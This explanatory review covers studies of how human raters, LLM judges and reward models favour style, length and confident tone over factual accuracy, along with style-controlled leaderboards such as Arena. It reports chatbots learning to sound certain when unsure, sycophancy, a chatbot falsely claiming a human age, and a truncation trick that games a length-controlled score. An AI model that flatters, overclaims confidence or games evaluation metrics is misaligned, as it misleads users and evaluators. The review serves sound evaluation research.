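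### Measuring human-likeness and warmth

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, measure tone without asking a judge for an opinion. Their human-likeness score, HumT, compares how probable a language model finds a text when different imagined speakers introduce it:

HumT(text) = log [P("He said" + text) + P("She said" + text)] / P("It said" + text)

P is the probability that GPT-2, a small early language model, assigns to the words. If the text is three times as probable when the speaker is a person as when the speaker is "it", the score is log 3, or about 1.1. "Hello!" scores above zero and computer code scores below zero. The program uses only the first 300 characters of a text, so a friendly opening can determine the score of a long answer.

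SocioT applies the same calculation to other pairs of speakers or verbs:

| Measure | Phrases that raise the score | Phrases that lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | "The friend said", and the same with lover, mentor or idol | "The stranger said", and the same with enemy, examiner or dictator |
| Social closeness | "My friend said", and the same with partner, husband, wife, boyfriend or girlfriend | "The stranger said" |
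| Status | "He commanded", "He proclaimed", "He demanded" | "He pleaded", "He mentioned", "He asked" |
| Femininity | "She said" | "He said" |

To validate the scores, Cheng and colleagues had four students each label 600 texts, 120 for each of the five measures, with half from LLMs and half from the web. For human-likeness, the students judged whether a text was more likely to come from a humanlike or a non-humanlike source. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they agreed above 0.6 on human-likeness and closeness, and above 0.4 on warmth. On average, the scores followed the majority's labels. Texts labelled warm, for example, had higher warmth scores, and the smallest such gap on any measure was 0.78 standard deviations. This is good evidence that the scores can be used to compare groups of texts, but much weaker evidence that they are right about any single answer.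 The students also worked on closely related research, so ordinary readers might agree less.

Human-likeness and warmth are related but distinct, with a correlation of 0.45 in LLM outputs. Both scores depend partly on content. In the researchers' examples, "David has 2 brothers" scores as socially close, although its wording isn't friendly, and the date the Korean War began scores as masculine. The researchers abandoned a measure of competence because they couldn't separate it from the topic of the prompt. The scores are therefore safest for comparing answers to the same question, as Cheng and colleagues do with the answers users preferred and the ones they rejected. Other researchers have since used the warmth score to check whether retraining made a model warmer.

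### Communication scores in health tests

Health benchmarks instead use written criteria for good communication. The best known is OpenAI's HealthBench. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion belongs to one of five categories, which *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) lists as accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. For the honey question, "says to wait until 12 months" would count towards accuracy and "explains botulism in plain words" towards communication. In the overall score, strength in one category can make up for weakness in another, so only the category scores separate accuracy from communication.

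HealthBench Professional, a later version, covers 525 cases based on clinicians' questions. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports its results with an adjustment for length, because longer answers can influence automated scoring. Style plays a small part in this version. *Position* (2026) classified 150 of the benchmark's 1,135 criteria as non-clinical, a group that includes formatting but also asking the user for missing context.

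Newer tests separate style from substance differently. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) scores conversational quality separately from clinical safety and from accuracy in carrying out tasks such as referrals. Its criteria for conversational quality include being brief and clear, asking one question at a time and not presuming to know how the patient feels. They also include being informative, which is a matter of substance, while empathy counts towards clinical helpfulness.

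Separate scores can show a weakness that a good overall impression would hide. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), a clinician rated a model's answers to 56 cases on several five-point scales. The model averaged 4.05 for communication but 3.52 for safety, although the clinician flagged only one incorrect fact. *CardioBench* (2026) warns that kind, coherent wording may earn good overall ratings even when an answer leaves out warning signs or alternatives. This is plausible, but the benchmark didn't test it.

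### Two tests of whether the scores are separate

Suppose an answer has one score for style and another for accuracy. Two kinds of edit can test whether the scores are separate:

| Edit | Style score | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| Change a fact but keep the wording otherwise the same | Should stay the same | Should change |
| Reword the answer but keep the facts | Should change if the edit affects the quality measured | Should stay the same |

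A judge that gives everything a 3 would pass a test that only checks whether a score stays the same when it should. Chen and colleagues therefore measure both how often a judge's verdict survives an edit that shouldn't matter and how often it changes after an edit that should. They prove that neither rate limits the other, so a judge can be perfectly stable under irrelevant edits and still never change its verdict after relevant ones.

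Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, ran both tests on models that are now old. They made 18 kinds of edit to 1,000 texts, including summaries of conversations, and had GPT-3.5 score each version for 11 qualities. Human annotators checked a sample to confirm which qualities each edit should affect. The table shows the average fall in two of the scores, where faithfulness means agreement with the source text:

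| Edit | Fall in fluency | Fall in faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Misspell words | 3.27 | 0.69 |
| Put sentences in the passive voice | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Contradict the source | 2.80 | 3.49 |
| Add details the source doesn't support | 0.27 | 1.01 |

The judge did fairly well at scoring accuracy while ignoring style. Changing the voice hardly affected faithfulness scores, though misspellings did lower them. It did badly at scoring style while ignoring accuracy. In one text, a man's friend tells him that other tablets are better than Apple's. The edited version, which is just as easy to read, says Apple is best and he should avoid Samsung at all costs. Yet such contradictions lowered fluency scores almost as much as misspellings did. Unsupported details had little effect on fluency scores, so the judge seems to have reacted mainly to contradictions of the source.

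GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at noticing changes that mattered but worse at ignoring those that didn't. Telling the models to consider only the stated quality helped slightly and inconsistently. Newer judges may follow such instructions better, but even a carefully worded prompt like Anand and colleagues' still needs the changed-fact test before anyone assumes that the judge ignores what the prompt excludes.

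Chen and colleagues tested whether seven more recent judges could tell when a scientific claim went further than its evidence. With each judge set to be at least 90% stable, changes of tone altered 5.3% of verdicts and changes of formatting altered 2.9%. But edits that made the claim go further than its evidence altered only 32% of verdicts, so judges that resisted changes in style were still not good at detecting changes in substance.

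### Edits that change both

The tests work only if each edit changes only one thing, but removing a hedge changes both the tone and the claim. Chen and colleagues treat it as a change of substance, and the judges they tested changed only 21% of verdicts when a hedge was removed. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), which tests how LLM judges rate research ideas, counts confidence as part of presentation and says a good judge should ignore it. A judge that responded to every change in certainty would do well in the first study and badly in the second.

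Health benchmarks disagree in the same way. HealthBench counts signalling uncertainty as accuracy, while *WHBench* (2026), a women's health test, counts handling evolving evidence as communication. If a chatbot stopped mentioning that the evidence on a treatment was still changing, its accuracy score could fall on HealthBench and its communication score could fall on WHBench.

Padding can also add claims. When Chen and colleagues had a model pad sentences without changing their meaning, it inserted phrases such as "as is well known". Three annotators checked 46 padded or elaborated sentences, and for 67% of the sentences, a majority thought the new version claimed more or less than the original. Blocking such phrases reduced the figure to 11%, but the annotators still disagreed so often about whether added description changed a claim that the researchers dropped both padding and elaboration.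 *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of tools for testing LLM judges, counts lengthening a response with "additional explanation" as an edit that should leave its score unchanged. But a judge may be right to change the score if the explanation adds a claim.

Human-like wording can itself be a false claim. In one example from Cheng and colleagues' data, a user asks how old the chatbot is. One model responds that it is 30 years old, and the other that it is an AI without a physical form. The first answer scores higher for human-likeness, but no rewording could make it true without removing the claim to be 30.

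## Experiments with deliberately flawed answers

Planting errors in chatbot answers helps show whether judges who prefer a polished but wrong answer have missed the error or don't mind it. Because researchers know exactly what is wrong with each answer, they can compare how much judges penalize a false claim with how much they penalize bad grammar, brevity or an unpleasant tone.

### Twelve answers to every question

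Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each of 40 general questions. The answers were of six kinds, each in a long version (about 100 words) and a short one (about 50). One kind was correct, three contained factual errors, and two had their facts right but imitated someone still learning English. GPT-4 sometimes left out the requested errors, so Wu and Aji checked the answers by hand and edited them where necessary. For a question about coping with stress, the answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. The one with minor errors suggested ten hours' sleep and meditation with a professional called John Zen.

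The judges were 377 American crowd workers, 20 people whom the researchers call experts, and two LLMs, GPT-4 and Claude-1. The experts had master's degrees from English-speaking countries but weren't specialists in the topics. In each comparison, a judge saw two answers to the same question and chose the better one or declared a tie. The researchers paired every kind of answer with every other, in both orders, which gave 5,280 comparisons. The experts judged only 200 of them.

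Wu and Aji turned these choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess. Every kind of answer starts at 1000 points and gains points by beating others, with more for beating a highly rated opponent. If two kinds have ratings R_A and R_B, the share of comparisons that A should win, counting a tie as half a win, is:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 200 about 76%. Each cell below gives the rating of the long version, then the short one:

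| Kind of answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 / 970 | 1162 / 1029 | 1482 / 1096 | 1320 / 1052 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 / 1002 | 1137 / 964 | 1415 / 988 | 1265 / 997 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 / 952 | 1024 / 873 | 1206 / 851 | 1182 / 891 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 / 937 | 892 / 832 | 861 / 710 | 979 / 782 |
| Correct facts, spelling mistakes | 1041 / 941 | 1138 / 986 | 1213 / 824 | 1126 / 841 |
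| Correct facts, bad grammar | 1015 / 921 | 1108 / 855 | 771 / 582 | 904 / 662 |

The crowd rated long answers with several major errors (1025) above short, correct ones (970) and about the same as long answers with bad grammar but no false claims (1015). GPT-4 penalized major errors more, but it still rated answers with them above answers with bad grammar, and it rated long answers with several minor errors above short, correct ones. Claude-1 ranked both pairs the same way.

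The experts did better, rating both the short, correct answers and the long, ungrammatical ones well above long answers with major errors. But they still rated a long answer with one minor error above a short, correct one. Their ratings are rough because they are based on so few comparisons.

Some of these preferences are defensible. The LLM judges' instructions mentioned the level of detail, and 100 words usually contain more advice than 50, so the long and short answers differed in substance as well as style. A reader could also find the John Zen answer perfectly usable. Rating advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day above sound advice in bad English is harder to defend. In its written explanations, GPT-4 sometimes pointed out major errors in a long answer but still preferred it to a short, correct one, so in those cases it gave the errors too little weight rather than missing them.

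### A separate Elo rating for each quality

If the trouble is how judges weigh accuracy against everything else, asking about accuracy alone should help. Wu and Aji's remedy, the Multi-Elo Rating System, replaces the single choice with three, and calculates a separate Elo rating from each:

- Accuracy covers factual correctness and logical consistency.
- Helpfulness covers relevance, depth and whether the answer addresses the question.
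- Language covers clarity, coherence, grammar and tone.

This worked for GPT-4 but not for the crowd:

| Answer | GPT-4, overall | GPT-4, accuracy | Crowd, overall | Crowd, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1482 | 1200 | 1091 | 1056 |
| Correct, short | 1096 | 1158 | 970 | 963 |
| Several minor errors, long | 1206 | 993 | 1032 | 1036 |
| Bad grammar, long | 771 | 1018 | 1015 | 1015 |
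| Several major errors, short | 710 | 746 | 937 | 955 |

In GPT-4's accuracy ratings, the short, correct answer moves above the long one with several minor errors, and the answer with bad grammar regains most of the points it lost. These ratings still don't fully separate accuracy from style. The ungrammatical answer contains no false claims, yet it rates only slightly above an answer with about three false claims, and below one with a single minor error (1120).

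These results also depended on GPT-4 answering the three questions in separate queries. When one prompt asked for all three judgements, GPT-4 again rated a long answer with a minor error as more accurate (1221) than the short, correct one (1146), even though the prompt told it to judge each quality independently.

### Why separate questions did not help the crowd

The crowd's accuracy ratings barely differ from its overall ratings. When asked only which answer was more accurate, the crowd still preferred long answers with several minor errors to short, correct ones, and it rated short answers with major errors almost the same as short, correct ones. In the published version of the study (2025), Wu and Aji leave the reason to future research, but the results suggest some possible explanations.

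One possible explanation is the layout. The crowd workers answered all three questions on one screen, much as GPT-4 did with the combined prompt, so their impression of one quality could have affected their answers about the others. But the layout can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 still placed answers with major errors near the bottom for accuracy when it used the combined prompt.

A more basic explanation is that separate questions can only help a judge who has noticed the error. They can help GPT-4 use what it has found, but they don't give a crowd worker new knowledge or a reason to look things up. Style is also little help in spotting errors. In *Credible Without Credit*, Peskoff and Stewart (2023) asked ten specialists to rate 200 chatbot answers to questions from their own fields. The answers averaged 4.5 out of 5 for coherence, but 38 of them fell into the two lowest categories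 for accuracy. One gave a toxicologist the causes of the wrong type of acidosis, which few people outside medicine would notice. Accuracy rose somewhat with coherence, so good writing was an unreliable clue to accuracy.

Crowd workers may also have read too quickly. The website made them wait 20 seconds before submitting, but reading two 100-word answers takes closer to 50 seconds at an ordinary pace. Their language ratings support this explanation, because spotting bad grammar takes no outside knowledge. They rated long, correct answers 1036 for language and long answers with bad grammar 991, a gap at which the correct answers would win only 56% of comparisons. GPT-4's ratings were 1415 and 560. But the experts' gap was also modest, at 117 points, so some people may not mind clumsy English.

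Even attentive raters let their judgment of one quality affect their judgment of another. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowd workers marked ten kinds of error in chatbot answers. To check their attention, the researchers swapped in some answers from other prompts, so a worker might see a product description under a request for a news summary. The workers rated these answers lower than the others more than 97% of the time, which suggests that nearly all of them were paying attention. But they also marked the misplaced answers as less factual and more self-contradictory, though they had been instructed to judge facts without regard to the request. The researchers suspect that people form a first impression and then find errors to match it. This is another case of the halo effect, and it occurs even when raters judge accuracy separately.

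### Confident wording hides errors from raters

Hosking and colleagues then varied how assertive the answers sounded. In hidden instructions, they asked the chatbots to respond either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way. The researchers hadn't planted the errors in these answers, so they checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true rates.

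Crowd workers missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

This shows a bias in judging, which is separate from whether confident wording changes what users decide for themselves. The experiment also changed the content of some answers, not just their tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one chatbot in its cautious mode said it didn't know much about that and described ordinary gin instead. The comparison with the researchers' own check partly corrects for such differences, but the researchers were not blind to their hypothesis when they did the check, and they call it an estimate.

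The study also suggests how much accuracy affects an overall score. One group of workers rated answers from 1 to 5 by their own standards, while a different group marked the errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, perhaps because many raters never noticed them. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, although being good may also have made answers sound more assertive.

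### Right and wrong answers in every style

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a program that scores answers in place of human raters. If its scores reward style over accuracy, the chatbot can learn to prioritise style too. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models for this problem. For each prompt, it includes a right answer and a wrong one, both usually generated by GPT-4o, and each written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and bold type. It compares every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one, making nine comparisons. A reward model passes a comparison if it gives the right answer the higher score.

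Imagine a judge that awards 1 point for being right and 2 points for each step up in style. The right answer's lead would then be:

| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right, concise** | +1 | −1 | −3 |
| **Right, detailed** | +3 | +1 | −1 |
| **Right, formatted** | +5 | +3 | +1 |

Liu and colleagues average the cells in three groups. In the three Easy comparisons, below the diagonal, the right answer also has the richer style, and this judge always picks it. The judge also picks the right answer in the three Normal comparisons, on the diagonal, where the styles match and the single point it gives for accuracy decides the result. In the three Hard comparisons, above the diagonal, the wrong answer has the richer style. The judge fails all three, which its overall score of 67% obscures.

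A judge that considered only style would score 100% on Easy, 50% on Normal by guessing, and 0% on Hard. The average is 50%, the same as random guessing, so only the separate scores reveal the bias. This judge would get a perfect score on a test that used only Easy comparisons. Many older tests risked a similar error because they took the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, so the better answer often had better style too.

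Real reward models resembled the imaginary judge. The best of nearly 40, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy, 74.7% on Normal and 46.6% on Hard, which is slightly worse than guessing. Its Hard scores were 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in programming. One model, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, had the opposite bias. It scored 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard, so it seems to have penalized extra length or formatting.

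In one example, a reward model barely penalized a factual error. It scored three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in physics. The first correctly said that it illustrates quantum superposition. The second wrongly replaced "superposition" with "entanglement". The third kept the error and added a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. The scores were 4.48, 4.47 and 4.66, so the error lowered the score by 0.01 points and the added clause raised it by 0.19.

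The grid doesn't isolate style perfectly. GPT-4o made the concise versions by summarising the detailed ones, which cut the right answers to the chat questions from about 350 tokens (words or parts of words) to 40, so a judge that picks the longer version may be rewarding information rather than style. The overall scores also include safety questions, where the right answer to a dangerous request is a refusal, and most models scored much higher on these than on the rest.

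Liu and colleagues tested Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a large reward model that scores correctness and verbosity separately. Its correctness scores separated right answers from wrong ones in the safety questions, but the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily in mathematics and programming, so separate scoring did not solve the problem. As with the crowd, a separate accuracy score helps only if the judge can detect the error.

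### One wrong fact against a sarcastic tone

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, compared the cost of different flaws directly. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a chatbot's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model. They took the answers of the highest-scoring chatbot in their experiments, introduced one kind of flaw into all of them, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again:

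| Change to every answer | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| As short as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96% |

The researchers planted the factual errors by hand, for example by changing "always" to "never". A language model made the other changes, instructed not to alter or remove any factual claims. Because the short answers were supposed to keep every claim, their result is more striking than Wu and Aji's, whose short answers probably said less. The comparison between errors and style isn't perfectly fair, since sarcasm affects every sentence and the error affects only one. But a single reversed fact can make an answer dangerous, as with the honey, and the penalty for an error was only a fifth of the penalty for brevity.

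Feuer and colleagues also told judges to score style, correctness, completeness, safety and conciseness alongside an overall verdict. Averaged over four judges, the correlation between a chatbot's style score and its overall score was 0.999, compared with 0.881 for correctness and 0.114 for conciseness. This is weaker evidence than the results from planted flaws, because when a judge writes all its scores together, the overall verdict may determine the style score rather than the reverse.

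### Whether stronger judges have closed the gap

Newer judges have narrowed the gap but not closed it. On RM-Bench, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version of *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) scored 91.9% on Easy and 70.1% on Hard, a difference half that of the 2024 Skywork model. A version less than a tenth of the size scored 54.8% on Hard, still above the older model's 46.6%. This suggests better training data, which Skywork's developers emphasise, matters more here than size.

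Removing one bias can create the opposite one. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader on a widely used benchmark. Each model chose between a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem and a correct one, which was either ordinary or padded. An unbiased model would choose the correct answer equally often in both cases. An older model chose it much more often when it was padded, but several of the newest chose it less often, apparently because their developers had trained them not to reward length. Similarly, *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that existing methods of removing bias consistently raised scores on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons and lowered them on the Easy ones.

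Hedging remains a problem for all five models. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. They argue that a good judge should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. When the correct answer was the hedged one, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Every model also significantly preferred the plain wrong answer to the hedged wrong one, so a chatbot trained on such scores would learn to sound certain when it isn't.

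The researchers reduced this bias without retraining the models. They averaged the difference in each model's internal activity between hedged and unhedged versions of the same answers. They treated this average as the "direction" of hedging and removed the activity along it before the model calculated its score. The same method worked for length but not for sycophancy, which seems to involve more than one simple feature.

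General-purpose LLM judges have many biases too. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 and found that even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model from early 2025, was highly susceptible to several. Other reported biases include favouring whichever answer comes first, scoring too generously and deferring to apparent authority. Like Chen and colleagues, *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) tests whether judges change their verdicts when they should, in this case after a planted fallacy makes the better answer worse.

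*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (November 2026) tested eight recent models as court judges, with a planted error in a lawyer's submission and the correct record available. The results were more encouraging about whether models adopt errors, which happened in only 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%). But the models openly corrected the error in just 9% of cases under ordinary instructions, and in 25% when the instructions spelled out their duty to do so, so a person reading the ruling would often not learn that the lawyer had been wrong. The test didn't compare the effects of style and accuracy, and the models may have remembered some cases rather than checked the record, so it doesn't show that they would resist a well-written falsehood when no record is available.

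*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an LLM's score as a multiple of the score people would give, plus an amount for each feature, such as length, that the LLM values differently than people do. Whereas length-controlled AlpacaEval corrects only for length, this method lets researchers estimate and subtract the amount for each feature. The corrected judge agrees better with people, but if those people are crowd workers who miss errors in confident answers, it will reward those answers too.

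### What caregivers say and what satisfies them

People can consider accuracy important and still behave as the crowd did. In *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* (2026), Huang, Cecil and colleagues surveyed 191 Americans who were caring for children. Before seeing any answers, participants rated the importance of eight qualities, and they could place no more than three at the same level. More than 80% gave accuracy and credibility high or very high importance. Nearly half gave empathy and warmth low or very low importance.

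Each participant then read six GPT-4o answers to questions about children's infections, in styles that ranged from brief to empathetic. They rated every answer for the eight qualities and for overall satisfaction, which gave 1,146 sets of ratings. A regression estimated how closely each quality went with satisfaction when the other seven stayed the same. An odds ratio of 2 means that one extra point for a quality doubles the odds of a higher satisfaction rating, and 1 means no association:

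| Quality | Stated importance | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | Middle | 2.53 |
| Thoroughness | Middle | 2.15 |
| Accuracy | Highest | 1.81 |
| Readability and style | Low to middle | 1.75 |
| Credibility | Highest | 1.52 |
| Empathy and warmth | Lowest | 1.48 |
| Clarity | Middle | 1.45 |
| Comprehensiveness | Middle | 1.05 (not significant) |

Accuracy came third, barely ahead of readability and style, while credibility and warmth were almost equal. The exact order is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals for usefulness (1.95 to 3.27) and accuracy (1.38 to 2.36) overlap.

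The participants' comments help explain why thoroughness mattered but comprehensiveness didn't. The most common complaint was that an answer was too long or slow to reach the point, and the next was that it lacked detail. Often the missing detail was something specific, such as when to take the child to a doctor. Some participants found warmth reassuring, but 18 rejected any show of empathy from a chatbot, and some of those 18 said it made them trust the information less.

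"Accuracy" here means how correct an answer seemed to the caregiver. Huang and colleagues planted no errors, and they left out qualities that take medical expertise to judge, such as how harmful an answer might be. Most participants thought most of the answers were accurate, and they agreed about accuracy more than about any other quality. A parent can care most about accuracy and still choose between two apparently correct answers based on which is more useful. Accuracy might then matter a great deal, but only when the parent notices an error. Wu and Aji's results suggest that crowd workers may not often notice errors, even when an answer recommends drinking ten cups of coffee a day.

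## Removing style effects from users' votes

Public voting sites collect far more judgements than any experiment with planted errors, but nobody has marked which of their answers are wrong. On Arena, users put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer, and these votes determine how the models rank. Long, heavily formatted answers tend to win, so the site's researchers estimate how much style contributed to the votes and subtract it. This adjustment, called style control, estimates how models would rank if their answers did not differ in the style features measured.

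### From votes to ratings

Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning wins and losses into ratings. It gives each chatbot a strength, β, and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Two equally strong models each win half the time, a lead of 0.5 in strength means winning 62% of votes, and a lead of 1 means 73%. A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The formula also predicts results for models that voters have never compared directly. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A should beat C about 69% of the time.

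This is the same curve as the previous section's Elo formula, on a different scale. Multiplying each strength by about 174 and adding 1000 gives Elo-style ratings. Arena calls the rescaling "purely cosmetic", since it leaves the predictions unchanged.

### A term for style

LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a post of August 2024 from the research group that then ran the site as Chatbot Arena, added a second term to the formula:

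P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ · z)

Here z records how the two answers differ in four features: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, list items and pieces of bold text. Each feature's coefficient in γ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. The method can separate γ from β because the same model's answers vary in length. If models tend to win more often when their answers are longer than usual, the length coefficient rises.

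The difference in length is relative:

(length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

Twenty extra tokens therefore count for 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500. The post then "normalizes" the result without saying how. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, fitted the same formula to their own vote data, and they explain that each of Arena's coefficients multiplies a standardised difference, so one unit is one standard deviation across all the comparisons rather than a difference of 1 in the fraction above. If the standard deviation were 0.3, an answer would need to be nearly twice as long as the other to lead by one unit.

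LMSYS published these coefficients:

| Features controlled | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Between equally strong models, an answer one unit longer should win about 56% of the time, or σ(0.249), which is equivalent to a 43-point rating advantage. A one-unit lead in any formatting feature alone would give a win rate below 51%, and a one-unit lead in all four features would give 58%. The second row shows how hard it is to separate the features' effects. When length is left out, the coefficient for lists more than triples, presumably because lists mostly appear in long answers.

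Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, and its answers are always one unit longer but have the same formatting. A 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of 0.405 in log-odds. Subtracting 0.249 for length leaves 0.156, so we would expect A to win only 54% of votes at equal length. Its lead shrinks from 70 rating points to 27.

### What happened to the rankings

In August 2024 the correction rearranged the leaderboard considerably. Tied models share a rank in this table:

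| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok-2-mini had the same rank before the style correction and were 14 places apart after it. Claude 3 Opus gained more from controlling for formatting than for length, even though length has the largest coefficient. The size of a model's correction depends on how its style differs from its opponents', and Opus presumably used little formatting.

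These models are long out of date, but the method is still in use. Huang, Wang and colleagues report that style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. Arena, then called LMArena, published its ranking program as open-source code. Its policy document, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), says that the company releases only a fraction of its data, so outsiders can audit the method but can't recalculate the whole leaderboard.

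Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the leaderboard for models with web search stopped applying the style correction by default and went back to the plain Bradley–Terry formula, because style seemed to affect votes differently there. In May 2026 Arena used the same technique to correct two biases unrelated to style, adding a term to the formula for each. Both appeared in comparisons that Arena had begun inserting into ordinary chats. Users favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies.

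### Tone and waiting time

The four style features that LMArena controlled for in 2024 did not include tone. LMArena's 2025 post *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and a label for tone, from very negative to very positive. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, assigned the labels, with instructions to ignore the user's messages and how cheerful the subject was. Controlling for these features lowered Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental in the ranking and raised Claude 3.7.

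Arena also reports that very positive answers won 64% of the time against neutral ones and 78% against negative ones. Neutral answers lost more often than they won against every tone except negative. These win rates don't adjust for which models wrote the answers, so some of the advantage may come from stronger models writing more positive answers.

Very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests this is probably because some users ask the chatbot to insult them for fun. In those cases, correcting for tone would penalize a model for following instructions. A tone label also can't distinguish a cheerful answer from a sycophantic one, and sycophancy led OpenAI to withdraw a GPT-4o update in 2025.

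Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that collects votes from people during ordinary chats. The application occasionally shows a user two anonymous replies, one from the model they have been talking to and one from another model. Replies 2,000 tokens longer than the alternative won 67% of these comparisons, and replies 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The percentages don't add up to 100%, presumably because of ties. Like Arena's figures for tone, they are uncorrected.

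Scale AI corrects users' votes for length, formatting and loading time. Controlling for all three dropped Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote some of the longest answers, from first to fourth and moved GPT-5 Chat from second to first. Controlling for formatting alone raised OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth. o3's answers often reached users without formatting, which is arguably a fault in how the model was connected rather than in what it wrote.

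Users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that people take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but adds that unmeasured differences between the answers could also explain the preference. When Scale AI controlled only for loading time, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking, which reasons at length before replying, fell from second place to seventh. That correction is fair if users were rewarding the wait itself, but it underrates the model if the extra reasoning made its answers better.

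### Citations that don't support the claim

*Search Arena* (2025) collected about 12,000 votes on chatbots that search the web. Users tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages didn't directly support the claims.

Citations resemble style features in that a program can count them as easily as bullet points, but each one also implies that the source supports the sentence. Controlling for the number of citations would remove the advantage of models that document their claims properly along with that of models that add irrelevant links. Telling the two apart requires opening the links, which many voters evidently don't do.

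### The same correction for an LLM judge

Arena's method has a forerunner in automatic scoring. In the AlpacaEval test, a version of GPT-4 compares a chatbot's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model, and the chatbot's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* what that percentage would be if both models' answers were the same length.

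Their formula has three terms inside σ: one for the model, one for the difference in length, and one for how hard each instruction is for the baseline. The length term flattens out, so a very large difference counts for little more than a large one. After fitting the formula to the judge's verdicts, they set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate.

To test the correction, they told models to be either concise or as detailed as possible. The baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, scores 50% against itself by definition. The table shows how far the instructions moved its score:

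| Instruction | Original win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 22.9% | 41.9% |
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Be detailed | 64.3% | 51.6% |

Before the correction, a developer could gain 14 points just by asking for more words, but afterward the gain was under two. The concise answers still lost eight points, which could mean they left out something useful or that the correction was incomplete.

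A correction for style can be gamed. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The formula then attributed the other answers' losses to their shortness and predicted a high win rate at equal length. This raised the score from 3.7% on the original measure to 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length term lowered it to 12.2%, still more than three times the original score.

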